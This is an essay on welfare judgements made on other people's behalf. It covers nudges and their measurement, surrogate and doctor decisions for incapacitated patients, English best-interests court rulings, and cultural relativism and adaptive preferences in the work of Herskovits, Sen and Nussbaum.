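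Hausman accepts that a planner can correct for false beliefs. But psychologists have found that people often make up their preferences as they choose, and Hausman thinks an economist who "purifies" such a preference is inventing a ranking. Hausman describes a friend, a borderline diabetic, who has two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. Her real preference may not be the one she has in the morning, because she may love food and never have got over a strict upbringing.

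Thoma poses a dilemma about purified preferences. If people already have these preferences, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible for most of the inconsistencies that economists study. If purified preferences are only what people would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now.

Thoma thinks a more modest method, developed by Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, survives these objections. The economist discards only choices that are clearly mistakes. He then counts one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when she could have the first. If she chooses differently in different settings, and neither choice is clearly a mistake, he doesn't rank the options. He would have to leave Mary's health plans unranked, which seems right, but the administrator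 still has to put her in one of them.

Sugden would stop ranking options on people's behalf. As Thoma explains Sugden's proposal, a policy makes people better off when it adds to the options they can choose from, because each of them can see that more opportunity is in her interest. This avoids guessing at people's preferences. But a manager who moves the fruit to the front neither adds nor removes an option, so the proposal doesn't help him decide whether to do it. It would also count a cigarette machine in Ted's office as an improvement, even though Ted might not think it made him better off.

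Hausman gives up the "as judged by themselves" test and relies on rules of thumb about what is good for most people. Fruit is healthier than mousse, being healthy is good, and mousse has no other important general advantage over fruit. He thinks this justifies putting the fruit at the front, but not a ban on mousse, because the nudge is weak and anyone who wants mousse can still have it.

This is more honest than presenting the planner's opinion as the diner's hidden preference. However, many diners would say that mousse has the important advantage of tasting better. People who set options for strangers also tend to impose their own idea of a sensible choice, so planners may mistake their own ideals for rules of thumb. Hausman's rules are safest when almost everyone accepts them, as with the signs painted on London streets showing pedestrians which way to look.

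### When a policy changes what people value

Mary's plan changes her opinion about insurance, but other choices change what a person cares about most. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a man who prefers to remain childless but knows that if he adopted a child, he would come to love the child and prefer being a parent. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad afterwards, so the nudge would pass the test, even though it pushed him towards something he didn't want and then changed what he wanted.

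Requiring his approval both before and after is not enough. Pettigrew describes another man who slightly prefers parenthood and would still slightly prefer it once he had a child, but would by then find life with or without a child far less worthwhile. Pushing him into parenthood would be a poor idea, even though he would approve at both times. The table shows how much each man values the two lives.

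| | Life without children | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Either man would keep his present values if he didn't adopt. Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times, and to average how much each self values the life it is in. The person chooses how much weight each self gets. Suppose both men give three-quarters of the weight to their present self and a quarter to their future self. For the happy parent, adopting scores

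¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38,

compared with 12 for remaining without children. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores

¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99,

compared with 120. Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if averages of this kind favour it both before and after, so the government could nudge the happy parent but not the unhappy one. The result doesn't depend much on the exact weights. Adopting comes out ahead for the happy parent if his future self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight, and for the unhappy parent only if his future self gets less than about 7%.

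The later self can't be the only judge. If his approval were enough, a government skilled at changing people's minds could justify anything it did to them. Sunstein himself recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. But a person deciding now ought to consider how he will feel later, and most people do. The best rule is therefore that a government may act only if the earlier self agrees after taking his later self into account. Pettigrew's test comes close to this, because the man sets the weights himself. If he gives his future self almost no weight, the government should leave him alone.

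Ordinary pension nudges raise the same question. Whether someone should pay in £200 a month instead of £140 depends partly on how much she cares about herself at seventy, and economists disagree about whether caring very little is irrational. Pettigrew thinks a planner should nearly always accept the person's own view of what is rational. For the many people who have never thought about it, he would require strong evidence of what they would decide if they did, which he admits planners will find hard to get.

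### Following people's own ideas of well-being

In 2015 the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defended a view they call *pragmatic subjectivism*. They argue that respect for persons forbids a government to base policy on any theory of well-being, including a subjective one. It should promote what each person it serves regards as good for them, whether that is pleasure, excellence or something else. This could be the right policy even if well-being is objective and many citizens are wrong about it.

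Haybron and Tiberius argue that governments should follow only those values that people think affect how well their own lives go. If a man likes crisps but doesn't think they make his life better, his liking for them wouldn't count. The woman's devotion to her temple would count if she regards worship as part of a good life, and a scheme that moved her gifts into a savings account would have made her worse off by Haybron and Tiberius's standard.

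A serious objection to this view concerns why a government should follow people's own values. If the reason is that people are usually right about what is good for them, the government needs some idea of what is good for them to judge how often they are right and which of their values to trust. The view was supposed to let the government do without such an idea. If the reason is respect, the policy may do people no good at all, and it is odd to call it a policy for well-being. For example, if knowledge is good for people and pleasure is not, a town that closes its library to pay for a funfair makes its citizens worse off, even if they approve.

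Haybron and Tiberius can accept this and say that a government has no business making people better off in ways they reject. That view is plausible, and a planner could combine it with any theory of well-being. But it is a better argument against imposing benefits on people than for spending public money on whatever they mistakenly think is good for them.

### Labels on cars and soft drinks

*When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows why planners can be misled when they call a nudge a success for changing average behaviour in the direction they wanted, as they usually do. Suppose some people drink too much soda because they never think about their health, while others think about it constantly and drink exactly as much as they should. A warning label might frighten the careful drinkers into giving up something they enjoy, and the careless ones might not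 read it. Average consumption would then fall without making anyone better off.

To see whether this happens, researchers need to know what each person would choose without error. Allcott and colleagues estimated this in two online experiments. In one, 1,267 American car owners imagined leasing a car. They said what they would pay each year for different models if petrol were free, and the researchers subtracted each person's petrol costs, based on how many miles they drove and what they paid for petrol. This gave a corrected value for each car that came almost entirely from the person's own answers. The participants then said how much more or less they would pay for a car that used a lot of petrol than for an economical one if they had to buy the petrol themselves. They earned more if their answers matched their corrected values.

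The more efficient car would have saved the average participant about $304 a year in petrol, but by their own figures, participants overvalued the less efficient one by $135 a year. The researchers then showed most of them a label, such as the official fuel economy rating or an estimate of yearly fuel costs, and asked them to value the cars again. Compared with a group that saw no label, they valued the less efficient car $59 a year less on average, which removed about 44% of the error.

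In the other experiment, 2,619 people chose between their favourite sugary drinks and sugar-free ones with a similar flavour, and about a fifth of them received a pack they had chosen. The labels were a magnified nutrition table, a warning in the shape of a stop sign, and a warning with unpleasant pictures. The corrected preference is much less certain here. The researchers assumed that an unbiased person would know as much about nutrition as a dietician and would never say she drinks more soda than she should. They then used earlier research to convert each person's distance from this ideal into dollars. This method counts a woman who did badly on the nutrition quiz as biased, even if she would love cola just as much had she done well.

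By this measure, people overvalued a 12-pack of sugary drinks by $2.56, when a pack costs about $4. The labels reduced what they would pay by $0.43, or about 17% of the error. (Allcott and colleagues give lower figures, 32% for cars and 11% for drinks, because they also count costs to other people, such as climate damage and medical bills.)

These averages don't show whether the labels moved the right people. One way to check is to square each person's error, so that errors in either direction count, and see whether the average goes up or down. The change is

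2 × average error × average effect + (average effect)² + 2 × covariance + variance.

The covariance is negative if the label has more influence on people who make larger errors. The variance measures how much the label's influence differs from person to person. The estimates from the two experiments imply the following changes, in squared dollars.

| | Cars | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Average move in the right direction | −12,400 | −2.02 |
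| Whether the label reached the people with larger errors | −15,500 | +0.26 |
| Differences in how people reacted | +30,400 | +0.74 |
| Total | +2,500 | −1.02 |

The drinks labels brought people somewhat closer to their corrected preferences, reducing the average squared error from about 8.1 to 7.1. The car labels barely changed the average squared error, which started at about 560,000. The estimate of whether the car labels reached the right people is also so uncertain that their total effect could easily be a gain or a loss. In both experiments, variation in people's reactions undid a good part of the average improvement. Allcott and colleagues don't expect the exact figures to hold in real shops, where there are more options and distractions.

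The label with pictures reduced demand for sugary drinks the most, so a planner who looked only at the average would choose it. But its effect on people who said they "definitely" drank more soda than they should was little more than a third as large as its effect on everyone else. These people, like Ted, say they want to change. Participants also disliked the label. On average, they said they would pay about $1 to keep it off a 12-pack and about $2 to have the nutrition table on one.

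Evaluations of nudges often leave out costs to the people being nudged. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) describes a field experiment in which households received reports comparing their energy use with that of other households. Allcott and Kessler found that the reports did more good than harm, but that the usual methods overstate the benefit because they ignore these costs, which were significant.

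## How well relatives, doctors and courts follow a patient's values

When a patient is unconscious, someone else has to decide for her, usually a relative acting as her *surrogate*. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, describe three rules that underlie the law in many Western countries, in order of priority. If the patient left written instructions (an *advance directive*), the surrogate follows them. If she didn't, the surrogate uses *substituted judgement*, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. If the surrogate knows too little about her to do that, he acts in her *best interests*, choosing whatever would be best for her.

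Substituted judgement and best interests can lead to different decisions about the same patient. Suppose a man told his daughter for years that he would rather die than live in a nursing home. He now has severe dementia and lives in one, where he laughs at the television and looks forward to lunch. He catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. His daughter may have to refuse the antibiotics if she uses substituted judgement, while a doctor who considers his best interests could reasonably give them.

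The doctor can reach that conclusion from what Harold enjoys now, without an external standard. His daughter's answer is also less certain than it looks, because Harold never said what he would want if he turned out to like the place, and people change their minds. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than a third of outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease changed their preferences about resuscitation or ventilation within a year.

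### How often relatives guess right

Researchers can't ask an incapacitated patient whether a surrogate's decision was right, so most use hypothetical cases. A patient might say whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if she had been in a coma for months and was unlikely to wake. Her surrogate separately guesses her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report a review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would have chosen, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either group.

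Later research has produced similar figures. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found that surrogates had a median accuracy of 71% in studies that included dementia or another cognitive impairment. Half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. The full range was 33% to 100%, but both extremes came from one experiment with only 14 pairs. In that experiment, all the surrogates who had watched a video of someone with advanced dementia guessed correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. Perhaps some surrogates know the patient well enough to predict their wishes but can't picture the illness.

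The evidence is mixed on whether talking with patients helps surrogates predict their choices. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that discussing treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate. Clayton and colleagues include a study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs in which the odds of a correct guess were nearly twice as high if the patient had spoken in detail about end-of-life care. In another study, of 2,750 pairs, surrogates were less uncertain when patients had had such conversations, but they made no fewer mistakes.

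People also overestimate how much they know. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. More than 80% thought they knew those wishes rather well or very well, but 42% were wrong about whether their partner considered it important to choose where to die. Only 7.5% were wrong about whether their partner considered it important to live without pain, which nearly everyone wants. On three questions about medical treatment, people who were confident they knew their partner's wishes got about half a question more right than those who said they knew little.

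### Agreement without insight

A surrogate can score well by guessing that the patient wants what most people want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013) presented 200 pairs of patients and surrogates in a Michigan emergency department with four choices about a hypothetical stroke. The first choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates agreed with patients 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always chose the drug would have been right 97.5% of the time.

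Statisticians use a measure called *kappa* to discount agreement that would occur by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Surrogates also chose the drug 97.5% of the time. If they had done so without regard to which patient they were deciding for, they would still have agreed with the patients in

0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 95.1%

of cases. The actual figure of 96% is barely higher, so

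kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18.

The table shows how surrogates did with the patients who gave the less common answer to each question. In the last trial, doctors would assign more patients to whichever treatment was doing better so far.

| Choice | Overall agreement | Kappa | Less common answer | Patients who gave it | Surrogates who matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | No treatment | 5 | 1 |
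| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 0.07 | Procedure | 19 | 2 |
| Drug or an ordinary clinical trial | 74% | 0.11 | Trial | 43 | 9 |
| Drug or a trial that adapts as it goes | 49% | −0.02 | Drug | 84 | 41 |

Bryant and colleagues warn that kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. They prefer another statistic, under which agreement on the first three choices is fairly good to excellent. That accurately reflects how often patients would get what they wanted, but it doesn't show that the surrogates knew anything about the particular patient. Patients with unusual wishes depend on that knowledge. Five people who refused a drug are too few to give a reliable rate, but the next two rows show the same weakness. The surrogates were fairly sure of their answers, rating their certainty between 7.5 and 8.4 out of 10 on average.

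### Projecting and overruling

Some surrogates guess wrong because they know too little about the patient, and others because they assume the patient wants what they would want. In 2001 the psychologist Angela Fagerlin and colleagues separated these explanations by asking surrogates about their own wishes. The surrogates' guesses resembled their own wishes more closely than the patients'. People in laboratory experiments who set limits on strangers' choices show a similar tendency. Assuming that a patient shares one's wishes may be sensible when one knows little about her, but the resulting guess will be wrong whenever her wishes differ.

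A surrogate may also know what the patient wants and choose something else. Batteux and colleagues asked 12 older British couples to imagine a burdensome treatment that might restore their health or might leave them dead, bedbound or unaware of their surroundings. Each person gave the lowest chance of recovery at which they would accept the treatment for themselves, and then for their partner. In the 11 couples the researchers analysed, the chance people required was about 9 percentage points lower for their partner than for themselves.

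Someone who was only projecting would have given the same answer both times. In interviews, participants said they meant to follow their partner's wishes but also wanted to give their partner a better chance of living. Batteux and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more careful to avoid a risk of death for someone else than for themselves, even though they predicted that the other person shared their preferences. The couples' study is small but fits that pattern.

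Some surrogates don't accept substituted judgement. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. If Harold's daughter gives him the antibiotics because he seems happy, a researcher would count her decision as a failed prediction, even if she knew exactly what he used to want.

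### Predicting wishes from data

If surrogates do little better than someone who knows only what most people want, a computer could make the same guess. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a program that would predict a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. They tested a very crude version, which ignored age, sex and religion. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise would not. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. (Surrogates did better here than in the full review, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

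In a 2025 Swiss study, Meier and colleagues asked people about three medical treatments, and 94.6%, 63.3% and 59.1% of them gave the most common answer. A program that always predicted the most common answer would be right about 72% of the time. Partners who made a prediction instead of saying they had no idea were right about 74% of the time. Many years of living with someone seem to have added very little to accuracy, at least on these questions.

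Researchers call such a program a *patient preference predictor*. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 surrogates, people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, and several thought it would give them a starting point. But they wanted to decide for themselves how to use it, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities. The other five wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have wanted.

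A program that follows the majority is wrong about the same patients as surrogates are. In the stroke study, it would have chosen the drug for all five people who refused it. More detailed data might help if refusers tend to share a religion or an age group, but Harold may have reasons that nobody else in his group has.

In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on a patient's writing and past treatment choices to predict that patient's answer. The model could pick up an unusual view if Harold had expressed it somewhere. However, his emails would mostly date from before his dementia, so the model would have the same trouble as his daughter in predicting what he would say about a life he never expected to enjoy. Researchers can test such a model on people who can still answer, but they can't check it against what Harold would want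 now.

### What doctors assume about disabled lives

Doctors are poor at predicting patients' choices, perhaps partly because they misjudge what the patients' lives are like. For *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues surveyed 714 US doctors in seven specialties in 2019 and 2020, with a response rate of 61%. When asked how the overall quality of life of people with significant disability compares with that of people without disability, 82.4% of the doctors answered "a little worse" or "a lot worse". The share was similar among doctors who had a significant disability themselves or a relative with one (84.0%) and among the other doctors (81.7%).

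In the Harvard Gazette's *Doctors share views on patients with disability*, Iezzoni, who has multiple sclerosis, called such assumptions "erroneous". Doctors can make bad decisions when they attribute values and habits to a patient without asking her. Some surgeons assume that a woman who uses a wheelchair won't mind losing a breast to cancer, and some doctors don't discuss contraception with disabled women because they assume these women don't have sex.

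The survey doesn't prove that the 82.4% are wrong. Its question covered an average across all disabilities, and a doctor could answer "a little worse" because he was thinking of chronic pain, or of buildings without ramps. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. Most outsiders would expect far fewer, hence the "paradox", but the figure could still be lower than the one for people without disabilities.

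Outsiders' mistakes are easier to see when they are asked about a single condition. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, a compilation by the campaign group Not Dead Yet, cites a 1994 study in which 86% of people paralysed by injuries high in the spinal cord rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency staff thought their own quality of life would be average or better if they had such an injury.

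*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared the moods of 49 people with kidney failure, who had a dialysis machine clean their blood three times a week, with those of 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a small computer that beeped at random times, and they rated their mood at that moment from 2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38 and expected to be unhappy most of the time, whereas the patients were mostly in good moods.

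The patients misjudged the effect of illness too. They guessed that their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, which is higher than the healthy people's actual mood. So people may not realise how completely they have adapted to an illness, and having been ill doesn't by itself make someone a reliable judge of how much difference illness makes.

### Error, adaptation or a different ruler

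Patients and outsiders could give different ratings because they use the scale differently. After years of illness, someone might call a day "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call ordinary. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues tested this in *Are They Really That Happy?* by having people rate 25 conditions from 0 to 100, including dandruff, a bad marriage and paralysis. The raters were 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. If patients just used higher numbers, they should have rated every condition higher and left the order unchanged. Instead, patients ranked their own disease higher among the 25 conditions than people without it did.

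This is good evidence that the scale doesn't explain the whole gap, but patients may still interpret the question differently. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the muscle-wasting disease ALS who had a feeding tube, suggests that people asked about their quality of life report the good things they still experience, without comparing their life with the one they had before. That would not explain the dialysis result, because Riis and colleagues asked about people's mood at that moment.

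Adaptation explains a good deal, but not everyone adapts. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites research in which some people's well-being declined for a long time after they became disabled. The dialysis patients had been ill for months or years, so the data on them don't show how the first weeks felt. The safest conclusion is that outsiders often overestimate how miserable a condition will make people, and can't infer from the average how a particular patient feels.

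Even an accurate mood reading wouldn't show what a patient values. Riis and colleagues note that people also care about meaning, achievement and identity. A cheerful dialysis patient might give up half his income to be rid of the machine, because he wants to travel or to stop depending on his wife. A doctor who learned from this research that dialysis patients are happy, and so discouraged him from seeking a transplant, would have made a new mistake about his values. (Others might dismiss a patient's contentment as an adaptive preference, but then they need a reason to trust the person's earlier values more.)

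### Savulescu and Veatch on whether doctors know best

The Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 1995 that doctors ought to judge what is best for their patients, all things considered. He rejected the idea that a good doctor supplies facts and leaves all the values to the patient. Practising medicine already involves value judgements, such as which treatments are worth offering. Patients also make choices that don't express their own values, or that rest on mistaken ones. According to Savulescu, a doctor who thinks this is happening and says nothing isn't respecting the patient. She should give her view and her reasons, and be ready to change her mind. If the patient still disagrees, she should let him decide.

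Savulescu called this "rational, non-interventional paternalism", although merely arguing with someone isn't paternalism in the usual sense.

The American bioethicist Robert Veatch argued in a 2000 article, *Doctor Does Not Know Best*, that doctors should stop trying to benefit patients by their own judgement, because they cannot know what would benefit them. A doctor may know that an operation adds two years of life on average. To say that it is best for the patient, she must weigh longer life against pain, and then weigh health against everything else he cares about, including his money, family and religion. She would also need the correct theory of well-being, and medical school teaches none of this. Doctors may even be worse placed than most people to judge, since someone who has given her career to fighting cancer probably values fighting it more than the average patient does. In an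 earlier article, Veatch suggested that patients should look for doctors who share their deepest values.

The surveys of doctors and emergency staff support Veatch's suspicion that doctors' own ideas of a good life influence how they treat patients. But he shows only that doctors have no special expertise about values, and their opinions can still be useful. A surgeon who has seen two hundred people live with a colostomy bag knows something about how a frightened patient may come to feel about one. If she tells him, he can explain why his case is different. Savulescu's approach has this advantage whenever the patient is able to disagree and isn't too intimidated to do so. When he is unconscious, only a relative or a judge can correct the doctor's mistakes.

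### Three English judgments

Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone making a decision for a patient who lacks mental capacity must act in the patient's best interests and consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. English law therefore combines both standards in one test and leaves judges to decide how much the patient's values count.

39 Essex Chambers' *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust (Respondent) v James (Appellant)* (2013) describes the case of David James, who was 68 and had been in intensive care for about seven months. His hospital asked a court for permission to withhold invasive treatment and resuscitation if he got worse, and his family opposed the request. He had fought off infections before, and he clearly enjoyed his family's visits. The first judge gave great weight to his family life and refused permission. The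 Court of Appeal granted it after his condition had deteriorated sharply, and he died before the case reached the Supreme Court.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), Lady Hale agreed with the first judge's reasoning but held that the Court of Appeal had reached the right result because Mr James was much more ill by then. Jones (2014), in *Case Comment*, explains that treatment can be worthwhile even if it doesn't affect the underlying disease, and that "recovery" doesn't have to mean a return to full health. It was enough that Mr James might regain a quality of life he would think worthwhile.

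Judges in the Court of Appeal had suggested asking what a reasonable patient would want. Lady Hale rejected this standard and said the test was meant to see things from the patient's own point of view. But she also said a patient's wishes need not prevail, since "we cannot always have what we want". Mr James would probably have wanted treatment until it became hopeless, and the court treated this as one consideration among several.

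In *Best interests*, Davidson took the ruling to mean that the wishes of a patient without capacity must be considered but can never prevail. Two years later, in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B*, a patient's wishes came very close to prevailing. Mr B was 73, had a long-standing mental illness and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. He had a badly infected foot and would soon die unless surgeons amputated his leg. He refused, saying that he wasn't afraid of dying and that he didn't want to go into a nursing home. Everyone agreed that he lacked the capacity to decide.

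The hospital argued that his wishes deserved less weight because his illness had shaped them. Mr Justice Peter Jackson, who had also been the first judge in Mr James's case, visited Mr B in hospital and disagreed. He wrote that thinking of Mr B without his illness and his unusual beliefs made no more sense than speaking of "an unmusical Mozart". Mr B was fiercely independent, and surgery would have taken away the little independence he had left and given him a future he didn't want. The judge ruled that amputation was not in his best interests. A judge who had imagined Mr B's "ideal self", cured of his voices, might have ordered the operation.

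In *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C*, also from 2015, the decision was based entirely on the patient's values. C was 50 and had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt. Her doctors thought her kidneys would probably recover with dialysis, but she refused it. She had always cared about youth, beauty, money and having a good time, and she believed she had lost her "sparkle" and would not get it back. Her daughters didn't want her to die, but they said the refusal was just like her.

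Two psychiatrists thought that C couldn't properly weigh the chance of recovery and so lacked capacity, but a third disagreed. Mr Justice MacDonald found that she had understood her prospects and given them less weight than other people would. He acknowledged that her reasons would horrify many people, but under the Act an unwise decision doesn't prove incapacity. She was free to refuse treatment, and she died soon afterwards. If he had agreed with the first two psychiatrists, he would have had to decide what was best for her, and her wish to live a life that sparkled would have been only one factor in his decision.

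## Judging choices across cultures and in foreign aid

In C's case, her daughters told the judge that refusing dialysis was just like her. A visitor to a foreign country may know nobody who could explain a choice to him, and may not realise that it needs explaining. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits raised this problem in the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), while the United Nations was preparing a declaration of human rights. He asked how the declaration could apply to all human beings and not just express the values of Western Europe and America.

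### Herskovits and cultural relativism

Herskovits argued that children absorb values from their society so thoroughly that it takes considerable training to notice, and that people end up convinced their own way of life is best. He added that nobody had discovered a technique for showing that one culture is better than another. He concluded that standards are relative to the culture they come from, a view known as *cultural relativism*, and that rights based on one culture's moral code would suit the rest of humanity less well. On this view, the woman at the temple learned to admire giving, and the visitor who wants her to save her money learned to admire saving in the same way.

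Herskovits also had in mind that Western governments had taken control of other peoples' affairs while telling them that their customs were inferior, and that some of the men who wrote America's documents on liberty owned slaves. In *Human rights*, Englund (2016) thinks this history was the real point, and that critics are too quick to call Herskovits a relativist. Herskovits also complained that Europeans and Americans had overlooked "the hard core of similarities between cultures". Englund's reading of those passages is fair, but Herskovits did state relativism as one of his three numbered principles.

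There is no technique for ranking whole cultures, but an observer can still object to one practice without having any view about the culture it belongs to. Similarly, a diner can tell that an oyster has gone bad without being able to rank French cooking against Japanese.

Herskovits's principle also uses a society's standard instead of the person's own. He wrote that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". Suppose the woman's sister grew up in the same house and wants to stop giving to the temple. Judging her by her neighbors' values would impose an outside standard on her just as much as judging her by the visitor's would.

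Julian Steward, another American anthropologist, doubted that his colleagues meant to approve of India's caste system, or of what he called the racial caste system of the United States. Young Germans had also realised their personalities through the Nazi youth movement. Herskovits had tried to deal with such cases by suggesting that a people's "underlying cultural values" could restrain a government that oppressed its citizens or conquered its neighbours. Steward thought this looked like "the fatal breach in the dyke", because someone would have to decide which of a culture's values to support and which to suppress. He also pointed out that the statement was itself a value judgement, although Herskovits had said that science gave no basis for value judgements.

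If every standard belongs to some culture, so does the standard that people should respect other cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains that relativism can't show that everyone ought to be tolerant, and it doesn't imply that tolerance is right in any particular society. For example, a visitor from a nation of zealous missionaries might be following his own culture's standards if he burned down a local temple.

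The philosopher David Wong has tried to connect relativism with tolerance by adding a separate principle, that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, this rules out a good deal of interference, because people could reject the visitor's values without making any mistake of fact or logic. But Wong took the principle from Immanuel Kant, who was no relativist, and a society that didn't accept it would have no reason to follow it. (There is some evidence that relativists are more tolerant than other people, which may be a reason to want them as neighbours but not to agree with them.)

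The American Anthropological Association changed its position in its *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999). Its members voted to start from the UN's Universal Declaration, and accepted a duty to "protest and oppose" when a society denies people, inside or outside it, the chance to realise their humanity. They still defended cultural differences, as long as one person's way of living does not diminish what others can do.

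Members of the American Anthropological Association never voted on the 1947 Statement on Human Rights, which Melville Herskovits drafted. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* says that he wrote it in a personal capacity. However, in *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale describes finding a letter in which Herskovits told the association's president that he had revised his draft so that the association could submit it to the UN. The 2020 statement keeps the commitment to human rights but adds that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of them on another. Anthropologists must still work out how to oppose a ban on educating girls, for example, without imposing anything on the government that passed it.

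### Wanting less because less is available

An outsider who ignores the culture and asks the woman what she wants may still get an answer that her circumstances have shaped. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster thought that this happens unconsciously. The fox turns away from his desire because it is unpleasant to keep wanting something he can't have, not because he has tasted a grape and found it sour.

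The fox has an *adaptive preference*, meaning one formed by adjusting to poor or unjust options. If we judge his life by whether he gets what he wants, he is doing well, and giving him a ladder would not help him.

The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that this makes people's satisfaction a poor guide to how deprived they are. He cited a survey from 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers near Calcutta said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Sen had no reason to think that the widows were healthier. They may have come to see aches and hunger as normal for a widow, or they may have been reluctant to complain to an interviewer. In either case, a government that sent doctors to the people who complained would have sent them mostly to the men.

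In *Women and Human Development*, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives examples from India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. Another woman, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and refused to promote them. She didn't protest, or even waste energy getting upset. Nussbaum also talked to women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they petitioned for water, electricity and a health visitor.

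Adapting to circumstances is not always a reason to distrust someone's judgement. The dialysis patients had adapted too, and their good moods were real. But Jayamma's calm does not show that her wages were fair, and her employer would benefit if we thought it did.

### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum uses these cases to argue against two extreme positions. The first, which she calls *subjective welfarism*, is that all existing preferences count equally, so a government would have no reason to bring clean water to people who weren't asking for it. The second, *platonism*, is that people's wishes are irrelevant to what is good, so it wouldn't matter that the women in Andhra Pradesh were pleased with the changes and wouldn't go back.

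Her own solution is a list of ten *capabilities*, things that people should be able to do and be. They include living a life of normal length, being healthy, being safe from violence, getting an education, having friends, playing, and taking part in politics. She thinks a just government must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each. Sen also compares people by their capabilities, but Nussbaum notes in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) that he sets no minimum and gives no list.

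This differs from an objective list theory of well-being because a government has to provide the capability, but each person can decide whether to use it. Someone who could eat well but fasts for religious reasons has the capability to be well nourished. By this standard, the visitor should ask whether the woman at the temple could afford proper food if she kept her 3,000 rupees. If she could, her government hasn't failed her in that respect, and she may give the money away.

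The list is also meant to leave room for different ways of life. Nussbaum (2014) describes capabilities as a space in which people can pursue flourishing as their own religious or secular views define it. In *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, Kao writes that Nussbaum also accepts that people may revise the list and put it into practice differently in different places.

But the list isn't neutral between ways of life. Nussbaum says something is wrong when a woman doesn't see herself as a citizen with rights, equal in worth to anyone else. A wife who thinks obedience is a virtue may go on obeying under Nussbaum's system, but her daughter's school will probably make the daughter less likely to agree with her. Nussbaum can reply that a girl who has never heard of equality doesn't choose obedience freely either.

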